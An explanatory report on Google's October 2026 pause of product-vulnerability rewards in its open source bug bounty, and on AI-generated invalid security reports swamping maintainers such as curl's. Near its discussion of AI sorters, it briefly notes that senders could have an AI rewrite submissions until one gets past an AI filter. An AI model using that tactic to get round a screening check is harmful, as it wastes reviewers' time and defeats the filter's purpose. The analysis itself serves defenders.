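# AI as both cause and remedy in open source security after Google's bounty pause

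## Google's open source bug bounty and the October 2026 pause

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting one category of report to its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP), a bug bounty that pays outsiders for privately reporting security flaws in the open source code Google releases. The category is product vulnerabilities, Google's term for flaws in the code itself that endanger users' data. Google attributed the pause to a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

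People now use AI to write vulnerability reports in bulk, and many of those reports describe flaws that don't exist. But companies such as Google and Microsoft are also using AI to find far more flaws in their own products, as *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (Arntz, 2026) points out. Several people handle a report before anyone fixes the flaw, and AI can add to or reduce their work at each step.

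### From a flaw to a repair

Anyone may read, copy and change open source code under the terms of its licence. A project's maintainers, often volunteers, review proposed changes and fix flaws. Bug reports used to be a small part of the job. According to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a popular project usually received two or three a week and a less popular one received one a month, with each report taking perhaps two to eight hours of unplanned work.

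A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to gain something the software should deny them, such as someone else's data or control of a machine. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, such as a mistake in code that no attacker can reach. A report of such a bug can describe the code accurately and still be invalid, because the bug is not a security flaw that the programme covers.

People who find a vulnerability usually tell the maintainers privately first, so that a fix exists by the time attackers learn of the problem. Schneier reports in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives the recipient 90 days before it publishes the details, and allows 30 more for users to install the fix if one arrives before the deadline. A drawback of private disclosure is that only the few people whom the project trusts with secrets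 can judge whether a report is correct, whereas anyone in the project can point out errors in a public one.

Those people triage the reports, deciding whether each one is real and serious, whether it duplicates an earlier report of the same flaw, and who should handle it. A reproducer, a test case that triggers the reported fault, makes this much easier. Without one, they must work out from the sender's description what should go wrong and then try to trigger it themselves.

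A confirmed flaw may get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone who uses the software can refer to it by the same number. An entry doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed. CVE-2024-9143, for example, is a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on. It was two decades old when Google researchers found it with the help of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected roughly 66,000 new entries for 2026, well above its original projection, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

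### How the OSS VRP works

Google has run bug bounties since 2010. Across all of them it paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, a record, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The OSS VRP is one of the narrower programmes. Google launched it in August 2022, with rewards that Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, put at $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project. (The top figure is a joke: 31337 is an old hackers' spelling of "elite".)

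The programme covers the latest versions of the software in Google's public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and in selected repositories elsewhere. The projects include the programming language Go, the web application framework Angular, and Protocol Buffers, a format in which programs exchange structured data. Google put all three in its flagship tier at the launch, along with the build tool Bazel and the operating system Fuchsia, according to iTnews' *Google attracting bounty hunters to open source projects*. The programme also covers repository settings, such as the rules on who may change the code, and flaws in other people's code on which Google's projects depend. For flaws in other people's code, the researcher has to tell the owner first, wait until 30 days after the repair, and show that the flaw affects Google's software.

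What a report earns depends heavily on its category. A supply-chain report is about how the code is stored, built or distributed: leaked credentials, for instance, with which an attacker could publish a doctored package in Google's name. Product vulnerabilities sit in the code itself. In its rules as they stood in September 2025, Google gave as examples memory corruption in code that reads files, failures in the functions that strip dangerous content out of web pages, and insecure code samples in a project's documentation. A residual category took in problems such as weak passwords on outside services. The typical rewards at that time were:

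| Type of report | Flagship projects | Standard projects | Low-priority projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | $3,133.70 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 | none |
| Product vulnerability | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 | none |
| Other security issue | $1,000 | $500 | none |

The best supply-chain report on a flagship project could therefore earn about four times as much as the best product vulnerability report, probably because an attacker who can alter a package reaches everyone who installs it. Markovic (2026) noted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has since moved to four tiers, from OT0 (Flagship) to OT3 (Low-priority).

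One valid report described on Google's overview page for the programme concerned Angular. A website can embed a page from elsewhere and restrict it with a setting called a sandbox. Angular could ignore that setting, which might have let an attacker run their own scripts inside applications built with Angular.

Under the 2025 rules, a researcher with such a finding would have filled in Google's vulnerability form, chosen the OSS VRP and given the repository's address. Google asked for the affected version, the impact, an attack scenario, instructions to reproduce the fault, and a proof of concept that its staff could build and run against a recent version of the code. The last two together serve as a reproducer. At the launch, Google promised to pass any report that belonged in another programme to whichever one would pay the most, according to BetaNews' *Google launches new Open Source Software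 Vulnerability Rewards Program (OSS VRP)*.

A reward panel then set the amount, normally between $500 and $7,500 for a product vulnerability in Angular. The panel judged impact by the most dangerous attack its members could think of, even if the researcher had missed it. It could pay less for a flaw that needed unlikely conditions, or that became dangerous only in combination with another bug not yet found. Several reports with one root cause typically earned a single reward. The researcher could keep the money or give it to charity, in which case Google offered to double it.

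These rules are generous and suit a programme that receives a modest number of careful reports. Reviewers promised to think harder about a flaw than its finder had. Google asked for a proof of concept, but its general instructions did not say it would reject reports without one. It reserved the right to cancel the programme at any time.

### What closed and what stayed open

Google announced the pause on X and wrote it into the programme's rules: from 1 October, "we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities submitted to the OSS VRP". On X, Google described the pause as temporary.

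Rudra (2026) observed in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* that the closure applies to projects in every tier. But Google had already stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3 in April, so the October closure ended rewards only for the two upper tiers, which hold the projects Google considers most sensitive.

The pause did not affect researchers who had reported a product vulnerability before 1 October. Google also continued to accept supply-chain reports, with rewards that, according to Rudra, ranged from $500 for OT2 projects to $31,337 for flagship ones. Google did not explain why it spared this category. Judging by the rewards, it had always valued these reports more, and it may have received fewer bad ones.

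There is also an exception for some Google Cloud repositories. If a flaw there affects a Cloud product, Google may still accept the report through its Cloud VRP, a separate bug bounty, though researchers have no assurance that it will. Under Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, that programme is meant to cover Google Cloud products and web services that handle fairly sensitive user data, with some exceptions.

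If the Angular researcher had submitted their report on 2 October, the OSS VRP would have been closed to them, however good the report was. Google suggested that researchers check whether a flaw affects something covered by another of its bug bounties and report it there. It also suggested the Patch Rewards Program, which pays between $100 and $15,000 for security improvements to open source projects, provided the patch stays in the project for a month. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* list better separation of privileges within a program and clean-ups of its integer arithmetic among the qualifying improvements.

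That is a different job from bug hunting. Someone who can prove that a flaw exists but can't write a fix that the maintainers will keep earns nothing. This appeals to Google because the improvement has already stayed in use for a month by the time Google pays.

Google has committed only to an update in the first quarter of 2027, while it continues to "reformat" this part of the OSS VRP. It has set no date for reopening and has not said that the category will return in its old form. Some coverage made the pause sound more definite, including Poireault's report that Google had suspended the programme "until 2027". Google's own pages were also briefly inconsistent. On 7 October, Rudra found the overview page still listing rewards of up to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities.

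By early December there was no news of a reopening. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reported on 13 October that Google was raising some rewards in its separate bounty for the Chrome browser and quadrupling the base rates there for memory safety flaws. So Google was still willing to pay outsiders, at least for the kinds of flaw it most wants reported.

### Google's reason, and the missing numbers

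Google attributed the pause to a "significant rise in automated submissions" and said the "vast majority" of these were not valid.

Google used the word "automated", not "AI", but journalists mostly took it to mean AI. *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026) even described the programme as "choked to death on AI slop". They had reason to read it that way, since Google had complained in March of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to the same programme, as *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) recalled. However, a script that runs a conventional scanner and submits every result is automated without using a language model, while a person who pastes a chatbot's answer into the form has used AI but automated very little. Arntz made the related point that an AI-assisted report can be valid and a poor one need not come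 from AI.

There is little reason to doubt the complaint, since Google gave up a source of real findings by closing the category, but the size of the problem is unclear. Google did not publish how many reports it received before or after the rise, or what fraction turned out to be real vulnerabilities. "Vast majority" could describe one real flaw in ten reports or one in two hundred, and in the second case reviewers have to read twenty times as many reports for each flaw they find. The phrase also applies only to automated submissions, and Google did not say what share of the total these made up or how many of the other reports were valid.

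Google also did not say how it identified automated reports, which affects how to interpret its finding that most of them were invalid. The finding is informative if Google went by the sender's behaviour, such as dozens of reports from one account within an hour. But if reviewers relied partly on the text, treating boilerplate phrasing or invented details as signs of a machine, the finding is to some extent circular. Bad reports would count as automated because they were bad, while sound reports prepared with AI would pass as human work. The valid share among reports made with AI would then be higher than Google's sentence suggests.

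## How the October coverage described AI's two roles

At least nine outlets covered the pause in the first eleven days of October. Most presented AI as the cause of Google's trouble, and some added that Google relies on AI to find flaws. Between them, the journalists made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that AI causes the flood of bad reports, that it finds real flaws, and that it could sort the reports. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, made all three in one article.

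### What Google said and what journalists wrote

Journalists had little to work with. Google had published a short post on X, a changed passage in the programme's rules and, back in March, a blog post about an earlier tightening of those rules. Some of the coverage went well beyond this material. The earliest of the nine articles, which Tom's Hardware ran on 3 October, was *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (Uko, 2026). TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) followed two days later, and the technology site BGR ran *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) on 11 October. These are some of the points on which the coverage and Google's own words differ:

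| Article | What readers learned | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| Uko | Submissions "halted until 2027" | An update due in the first quarter of 2027, with no reopening date |
| Uko | "Thousands of sloppy reports" | No number of reports |
| Fadilpašić | A "significant rise" in AI submissions | A "significant rise in automated submissions" |
| TechSpot | Google warned of "slop" and hallucinated data | Most automated submissions were "not valid" |
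| TechSpot | Reports of particularly dangerous flaws are still welcome | No such exemption |
| Garland | Google suspended the whole bounty | Only product vulnerabilities closed |

TechSpot's unsourced claim that dangerous flaws are exempt is the error most likely to do harm. A researcher who found a serious flaw in Go and relied on it would prepare a report that the OSS VRP no longer accepts. The wrong date matters less, though it could lead researchers to hold their findings for a January reopening that Google never promised. Poireault gave the same date but added that Google had announced only an update.

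The mention of hallucinated data probably comes from Google's March blog post. According to Keverenge, who covered the pause for Android Authority, Google complained in that post about two kinds of bad report. Some invented explanations of how a flaw could be triggered. Others described genuine coding mistakes, such as a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data), but in code that no attacker could reach or where the mistakes hardly mattered. In October Google said only that the reports were not valid, so it may have been receiving more of both kinds or mostly one of them.

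Some outlets had already misreported the March changes. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reported that Google had halted AI-generated submissions, and Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) repeated the claim in April. Rudra describes no such ban and says Google asked for stronger proof of certain flaws and later withdrew some rewards. AI reports were still arriving in large numbers in October, which would have puzzled readers who believed the spring coverage.

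Garland made a different kind of mistake by listing HackerOne, with curl and Intel, as organisations that had suspended their bounties over low-quality reports. HackerOne runs bug bounties for others, and it did not shut down. The programme that stopped taking new reports appears to be the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open source software, as Kovacs and Privacy Guides reported. It had funded rewards for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. Node.js lost that money but continued to accept reports through HackerOne, according to Slashdot.

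The mix-up also hides a difference in motive. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws and that open source projects' capacity to fix them had not kept up. Google complained that most of the automated reports described nothing worth fixing. Better filtering would help Google, but it would do little for a project with more real flaws than its maintainers have time to fix.

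Keverenge also credited TechRadar with the first report of the pause, but Fadilpašić's TechRadar article appeared on the afternoon of 5 October, two days after Uko's article and hours after Markovic's in Help Net Security and Poireault's in Infosecurity Magazine.

### AI as the cause of the flood

The dominant claim was that AI had caused the pause. Fadilpašić wrote of "another" bounty lost to AI slop, presenting the pause as one of a series. Markovic placed it after months of complaints from maintainers and bounty programmes about poor AI-assisted reports. TechSpot blamed "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language. That is a different problem, because a project can refuse AI-written code and still receive any number of AI-written reports about its existing code.

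Arntz offered the fullest explanation. A bounty gives people a reason to submit reports, and generative AI lets them produce polished-looking ones with little effort, so some submit in bulk. In this view, AI has exposed an older weakness in the economics of disclosure, because plausible reports are now much easier to file but still take a lot of human work to prove or disprove. It follows that bounties always relied on the effort of writing a convincing report to limit submissions, even if nobody designed them that way.

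That explanation is persuasive, but it rests on incentives, and the October articles included no figures from Google to test it. Showing that AI caused the rise would require the number of reports before and after the increase, the share that were valid in each period, and a way to identify AI-assisted reports that doesn't rely on their being bad. It would also require ruling out other causes, such as an influx of newcomers attracted by the rewards or wider use of conventional scanners.

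Other sources give figures of roughly this kind. Axios reported that some open source projects now receive hundreds of reports at a time, where even popular ones used to get a few a week. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, the bounty platform Bugcrowd said that its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Most turned out to be "false positives or low-quality AI-generated findings". The Bugcrowd figures are more useful because they cover both volume and quality, but the quoted phrase combines mistaken reports of any origin with poor ones made by AI. They support the general story but don't show how much of the increase came from AI or what happened at Google.

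Google could probably test part of Arntz's argument with its own records. Between April and October, only product vulnerabilities in the upper two tiers of projects could earn a reward. If automated reports about the lower tiers dropped off in those months while reports about the upper tiers kept rising, that would suggest that people were submitting in bulk for the reward, with AI making it easy. If the reports continued at the same rate in both, the reward would matter less than Arntz supposes. Perhaps the senders never read the rules, or wanted something other than money. The comparison would be imperfect because Google had also demanded stronger proof for some upper-tier reports in March.

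### AI as a finder of real flaws

Keverenge's article focused on the contrast between the pause and Google's enthusiasm for AI bug hunting. Google's PageBreak agent had found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's own web applications. Such flaws let an attacker run scripts in another person's browser. Other internal agents reportedly prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. In March, the same month in which Google complained of a surge in AI-generated reports, two of its vice presidents wrote hopefully about open source security in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), saying that Google was "shifting from identifying open source security threats to solving them".

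The contrast is fair as a comment on Google's publicity. But Keverenge concluded that AI had apparently become "so good at helping people find bugs" that Google had to close one of its channels for reporting them. Google's complaint about invalid submissions suggests otherwise. The article's own headline, "too many reports, not enough bugs", is more accurate.

Google can praise AI and turn away the reports it produces without contradicting itself. If a tool flags 100 suspected flaws and five are real, a company that tests all 100 before telling anyone will announce five discoveries, while a bounty hunter who forwards all 100 will send five valid reports and 95 invalid ones. The tool performed equally well both times, and the difference is who did the checking. Arntz made much the same point, saying that AI can support real discovery if it is coupled with validation, the removal of duplicates,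 and proof.

A count of discoveries is only part of the evidence that AI finds real flaws. The people responsible for the code also need to have confirmed the findings, ideally by fixing them. Judging whether the tool is worth using also requires knowing how many false alarms it raised and how many hours people spent on them. Keverenge gives the PageBreak total without a count of false alarms. That total also concerns Google's own web applications, where Google's staff can test and repair suspected flaws themselves, so it can't settle how well AI does on open source code that volunteers maintain. Garland mentioned more than 1,000 vulnerabilities that AI had recently identified in Linux, which is open source, but the number alone doesn't show how many of them the maintainers confirmed or how serious they were.

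Valid vulnerability reports can also cause problems. Keverenge relayed a warning from GrapheneOS, a project that builds a security-focused phone system from Android's code. GrapheneOS said Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models had discovered inside and outside the company, and that the volume was affecting how Google handles Android security fixes and applies them to older versions. GrapheneOS depends on those fixes and would notice delays, but as an outsider it may not know their cause. If GrapheneOS is right, real flaws are straining one part of Google while invalid reports strain another, and closing a bounty category reduces only the strain from invalid reports.

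### AI as a sorter of reports

After describing the imbalance between sending reports and checking them, Arntz wrote that the solution "seems obvious": let AI handle the submissions and pass only those it can validate to the engineers. Arntz expected this to annoy some bug hunters, who would feel as if they were trying to get past a chatbot to reach a human. But it might also drive away the less serious ones and leave more room for people who know what they are doing. The article also mentioned less ambitious controls that Google could introduce during the pause, such as requiring a proof of concept and limiting how many reports one person may send.

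Arntz cited no test of such a sorter. AI's ability to find flaws does not show that it can reliably recognise them in other people's reports, because misses do more harm in sorting than in searching. A search tool that overlooks nine flaws in ten is still useful, because people can fix the tenth. If a sorter rejects nine real reports in ten, the recipient remains unaware of flaws that at least one outsider already knows about.

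Sorting also takes more than one skill. Running the reproducer and seeing that nothing happens may be enough to catch an invented explanation. A coding mistake in unreachable code is harder to catch, because the mistake is real and a test that calls the code directly may trigger it. The sorter then has to judge whether an attacker could reach that code in the finished program.

One could evaluate a sorter by running it on past reports with known outcomes and counting the real flaws it rejected separately from the invalid reports it let through. A single accuracy figure would be misleading because, if only ten of 200 reports describe real flaws, a sorter that rejects everything is right 95% of the time without finding any of them. A sorter that rejects 90% of the invalid reports and keeps 90% of the real ones would leave engineers with 28 reports to read, nine of them real, and would lose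 one real flaw. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how serious the lost flaw is. A test on old reports could also overstate how well the sorter would work in practice, since people who know that an AI is judging their submissions can have another AI rewrite them until one gets through.

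## Why AI makes invalid reports cheap to send and costly to reject

A reviewer has to work out what is wrong with a report before rejecting it. The fault may not exist, or it may lie in code no attacker can reach. It may be a real bug that is of no use to an attacker, a flaw someone else has already reported, or one that belongs to a different programme. Google's phrase "not valid" could cover any of these, and some take far longer to recognise than others.

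### How reports fail

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that he estimates runs in up to 30 billion places. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for a talk on 6 October, he examined a report of a fault that a person or, more likely, a chatbot had invented. The report attributed the fault to a function that did not exist. The sender had included output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails, but the debugger session, the crash and the contents of the processor's registers were all made up.

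Stenberg had used the same example in a February talk. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of that talk, dates the report to May 2025. The sender claimed a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and supplied a proof of concept and a description of the test set-up. Stenberg said he "wasted far too much time" on it. A search for the function's name would have exposed the report in seconds, but a maintainer looking at a crash log has little reason to start there.

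In March, Google complained about hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a flaw, which are a slightly different problem. The code can be faulty even when the explanation is invented, so a reviewer who follows the steps and sees nothing happen has disproved the explanation but not necessarily the flaw. It isn't clear how common these reports were. Keverenge wrote that "some" submissions contained such explanations, while CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) has "many" but groups them with reports of bugs that had little effect on security.

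Google's other example was a buffer overflow in unreachable code. Suppose a function copies a name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. A tool that examines only that function will flag it, but nothing can overflow if the only code that calls it passes names of at most 20 bytes. To reject the report, the reviewer has to trace every route by which outside data might reach the function and show that none can cause an overflow. The maintainers may still want to add the check, in case someone later calls the function with longer names.

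Other bugs are reachable but harmless. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open source projects for cloud computing, gives the example of software that only someone with root access (full control of the machine) can use. Someone who makes that software do something privileged gains nothing they didn't already have. Whether a bug is a vulnerability therefore depends on the project's threat model, its assumptions about who might attack and what they can already do. Those assumptions are often not in the code. In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

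Exaggerated reports like these can also make work for people outside the project. *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), a complaint from the open source colour-management project Little CMS, objects to "inflated CVEs", catalogue entries that overstate a bug. Users of the software may then have to work out whether the entry affects them.

Duplicate reports are hard to classify because the flaw they describe may be real. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, said that reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He blamed people who run the same tools on the same code. Private reporting probably makes this worse, since senders can't see what others have sent. Duplicates also make the share of valid reports hard to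 compare between projects. If ten people report one real flaw, a project that counts every correct report as valid will count ten, while a project that also requires reports to be new will count one. Neither Keverenge nor CSO Online mentions duplicates in describing Google's March complaint, so they may have been a smaller problem for Google than for Linux.

Finally, a report can describe a new and serious flaw and still be outside the programme's scope. Besides the Cloud VRP, Google has a separate bounty for flaws closely tied to its AI products, as Poireault explained. The OSS VRP's definition of a product vulnerability, which Markovic quoted, requires a substantial effect on "the confidentiality or integrity of user data". It does not mention availability, so a flaw that only lets an attacker crash a program appears not to qualify, although many projects would treat it as a vulnerability.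 Out-of-scope reports should be the quickest to reject, provided the sender has described the flaw accurately.

### What the sender stands to gain

Suppose a report costs $0.50 to generate and has a 2% chance of earning $100. These figures are illustrative, though $100 is the bottom of the OSS VRP's reward range. Someone who sends 1,000 such reports spends $500 and can expect to earn about $2,000, while the programme receives about 980 reports that earn nothing. The sender profits as long as more than one report in 200 succeeds.

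Fifty cents may be too high. Stenberg's October slides quote Contrast Security on an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each. These were raw findings, but AI can also turn them into reports cheaply. The sender doesn't have to spend time submitting them either. Axios reported that OpenClaw, an open source AI agent, lets almost anyone set up a system that searches projects for bugs and submits reports by itself.

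If someone working by hand needs ten hours to find and write up a suspected flaw, and values their time at $20 an hour, the report costs them $200. A $100 reward wouldn't cover that even if success were certain, and a $500 reward would cover it only if the chance of success were at least 40%. People working by hand therefore had good reason to be fairly confident before they sent a report.

A person who generates reports has no such reason, and would lose money by checking them. If each of 50 reports has a 2% chance of earning $100, the batch earns $100 on average. At an hour per report, checking all 50 would cost $1,000 of the sender's time. Sending them unchecked costs $25 and leaves the programme's reviewers to find any valid report.

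Penalties do little to discourage invalid reports. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but Stenberg (2025) pointed out in *Death by a thousand slops* that this mainly worries experienced users, since a newcomer can open another account the following week.

Competition can make mass submission unprofitable. If ten people run the same tool on the same code and only the first to report a flaw gets paid, each person's average chance of being paid falls to 0.2% and the expected return to $0.20, which is less than the report cost. But senders can't tell how many rivals they have, so this may not deter them, and the obvious way to beat rivals is to send the report sooner, with even less checking.

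Stenberg suspected that money explained many of the invalid reports curl received. The project used to pay from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and he told his February audience that this was why senders labelled every report critical. But he also thought that many of them sincerely believed they were helping. By Brockmeier's account, a member of the same audience said that their project had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Bounties can't explain that increase, but the ease of sending reports can explain part of it. When a report takes almost no effort, even a weak motive, such as the hope of public credit or trust in what a chatbot has said, is enough for someone to send one.

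### What each real flaw costs the recipient

The time a recipient spends per real flaw is the hours per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. At four hours each, 100 reports take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. That comes to about 27 hours per real vulnerability if 15 of the reports are valid, and 80 hours if only five are. Valid shares at curl have been roughly 15% in better periods and 5% in worse ones. The table also includes the 2% share from the sender's calculation.

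| Hours per report | Hours per real flaw at 15% valid | At 5% valid | At 2% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 27 | 80 | 200 |
| 8 | 53 | 160 | 400 |

The range of two to eight hours is an informed estimate by Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that supports maintainers. He gave it to Axios as a supposition ("if it takes a maintainer two to eight hours"). He stated it more firmly at the KubeCon Europe conference, according to Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point*, but there he was talking about security-related "PRs", which usually means proposed code changes.

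An assumption of four hours of work per report seems about right. According to Stenberg's figures from July 2025, each report to curl occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. In his October 2026 slides, he put the time at "hours to days per issue", and CNCF also speaks of hours to days.

Contrast Security calculated a labour cost of $128,000 for the findings in its scan, about 400 times the cost of the scan itself, even though it allowed only 30 minutes per finding. The company sells security software and may well want raw AI scans to look expensive, but its figure works out to about $72 an hour, which is plausible for a security engineer.

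At that rate, a recipient who spends 200 hours to find one real flaw spends $14,400 on labour and $100 on the reward, which is less than 1% of the total. Payouts alone therefore give little indication of what it costs to find a flaw, and cutting rewards will save very little unless it also reduces the number of bad reports.

Most of the time spent on a report goes into deciding whether it is right. A real flaw then requires further work, which Stenberg (2026) lists in *The pressure* as writing a patch, finding out when the bug entered the code, and drafting a detailed public advisory, all while keeping the researcher and the rest of the team informed. An invalid report requires none of this, but according to Stenberg's October slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, so an invalid report can still take much of the time that a valid one would.

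Maintainers could once shorten the work by asking the sender a question. Robinson told Axios that many senders now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions about the flaws they report. In the February slides *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg called the person between the maintainer and the AI a "copy-and-paste proxy" for the AI. A maintainer who asks such a person where the crash happens may get an apology and a new, equally unreliable explanation that also needs checking.

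Dividing hours by valid share assumes that every report takes equally long to review. Suppose instead that reviewers can dismiss an invalid report in one hour but need eight for a valid one. If five of 100 reports are valid, reviewing them all takes 135 hours, or 27 per real flaw. That is about the same as with a 15% valid share at four hours per report, so a project could gain as much from faster rejection as from tripling the share of valid reports. But reviewers who hurry may reject real reports, which Stenberg's February slides list among the risks of the flood. A reviewer who has dismissed 19 invented flaws may also fail to recognise that the twentieth is genuine.

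Averages also don't show how much a bad report burdens each maintainer. Stenberg works on curl full time, so he could lose three hours and still have time for other things. In July 2025, after a week in which eight reports arrived, he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could take all of it.

### Bad reports before AI

People sent bad reports long before chatbots. Stenberg's February slides give examples under the heading "Stupidity is not AI exclusive". Some people reported finding a git repository, which stores a project's code and history, even though curl's code is public. Others complained that curl could read files through "file://" addresses, which is their intended purpose. Stenberg estimates that even before AI, only about one report in six described a real security flaw. At four hours a report, that is about 24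 hours per flaw.

Most reports were already invalid before AI, but their number was limited because someone had to spend time writing each one. Many were also easy to spot. A maintainer can dismiss "git repository found" after reading the title. The HTTP/3 report took much longer to dismiss because it looked like the work of someone who knew what they were doing.

A detailed report used to be a fair sign of effort. Few people could write a coherent account of a crash, with debugger output and steps to reproduce it, unless they had seen the program crash, and anyone skilled enough to fake one could probably have found a real bug. Maintainers could therefore reasonably deal with the most thorough reports first. Now a chatbot produces the same detail whether or not anyone has run the program, so a maintainer who still prioritizes thorough-looking reports may be reviewing the invented ones first.

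Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open source projects, said in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* that the reports look potentially legitimate at first glance and so take time to refute. The reports are also long, whereas Stenberg recalled that maintainers once had to press senders for more information. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings, and argues that the length slows reviewers even when the flaw is genuine.

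AI can also help honest researchers who have found a real flaw but write poor English. They used to risk looking like time-wasters, and AI can now help them explain the flaw clearly. But the recipient needs evidence other than clear writing that the sender did the work. A reproducer is much better evidence than prose because the recipient can run it and see whether the program fails.

### Why "written by AI" doesn't mean "invalid"

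Maintainers soon learned to recognise AI prose. The signs Stenberg cites include perfect English, titles with every word capitalised, too many bullet points and, above all, politeness. He told the February audience that no human ever began a report by apologising for having found a problem. These signs are evidence that the sender used AI, but much weaker evidence about whether the flaw exists, which depends on the code.

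Curl's figures support Arntz's point that AI-assisted reports and bad reports are not the same thing. In the first half of 2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as AI slop and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. Roughly three-quarters were neither, although he suspected that AI had written some of them too. If curl had been able to delete the obvious AI reports before anyone read them, 80 of every 100 reports would have remained, five of them valid. At four hours per report, the review time per real flaw would have fallen only from 80 hours to 64.

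By April 2026, a project that rejected every AI-assisted report would have lost most of the valid reports along with the invalid ones. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now used AI to some degree, while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. When nearly everyone uses AI, knowing that a particular sender did barely changes the odds that the report is valid.

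The way AI reports fail had also changed. Earlier failures included a made-up function and a faked crash, but in his October slides Stenberg describes AI reports as technically correct and "often wrong about security". He adds that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. If better tools raise the valid share from 5% to 15% but double the time per report from four hours to eight, the time spent per real flaw falls from 80 hours to about 53. But assessing 100 reports then takes 800 hours instead of 400, and the project has to find that time before it can fix anything.

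## What other bug bounties and projects recorded

Several other projects and bounty platforms have released the kind of figures that Google has not, and curl's are the most detailed. Stenberg's blog and weekly email show that the project was flooded with reports of invented flaws in 2025 and received even more reports, most of them accurate, in 2026.

### How curl's bounty ended

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports curl received more than doubled, while the share that were valid fell from about 15% to 5%. Stenberg first tried to deter bad reports while still paying for good ones. In a May 2025 post, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, he announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions, and curl would instantly ban anyone whose report it considered AI slop. He had not yet seen a valid report made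 with AI's help.

The bad reports kept coming, and curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad ...". Curl also stopped helping researchers claim rewards from anyone else for flaws in curl.

At the same time, the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which makes the next few weeks hard to interpret. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it too early to say why, and the new inbox had already received some AI slop. Later that month, Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, wondered whether some senders hadn't found the new address yet. The team also couldn't label security reports as AI slop on GitHub, so curl lost its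 usual way of counting bad reports just after it stopped paying bounties.

Curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### More reports, and better ones

By mid-April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. One day in May brought 18, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compared to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. These figures and the valid shares give a rough idea of how the team's work changed:

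| Period | Reports a month | Valid share | Real vulnerabilities a month | Other reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 15% | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 5% | 0.9 | 17 |
| April 2026 | 36 | 15% | 5.4 | 31 |

The monthly counts are estimates. The 2025 count is half the April rate, because Stenberg wrote in April that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

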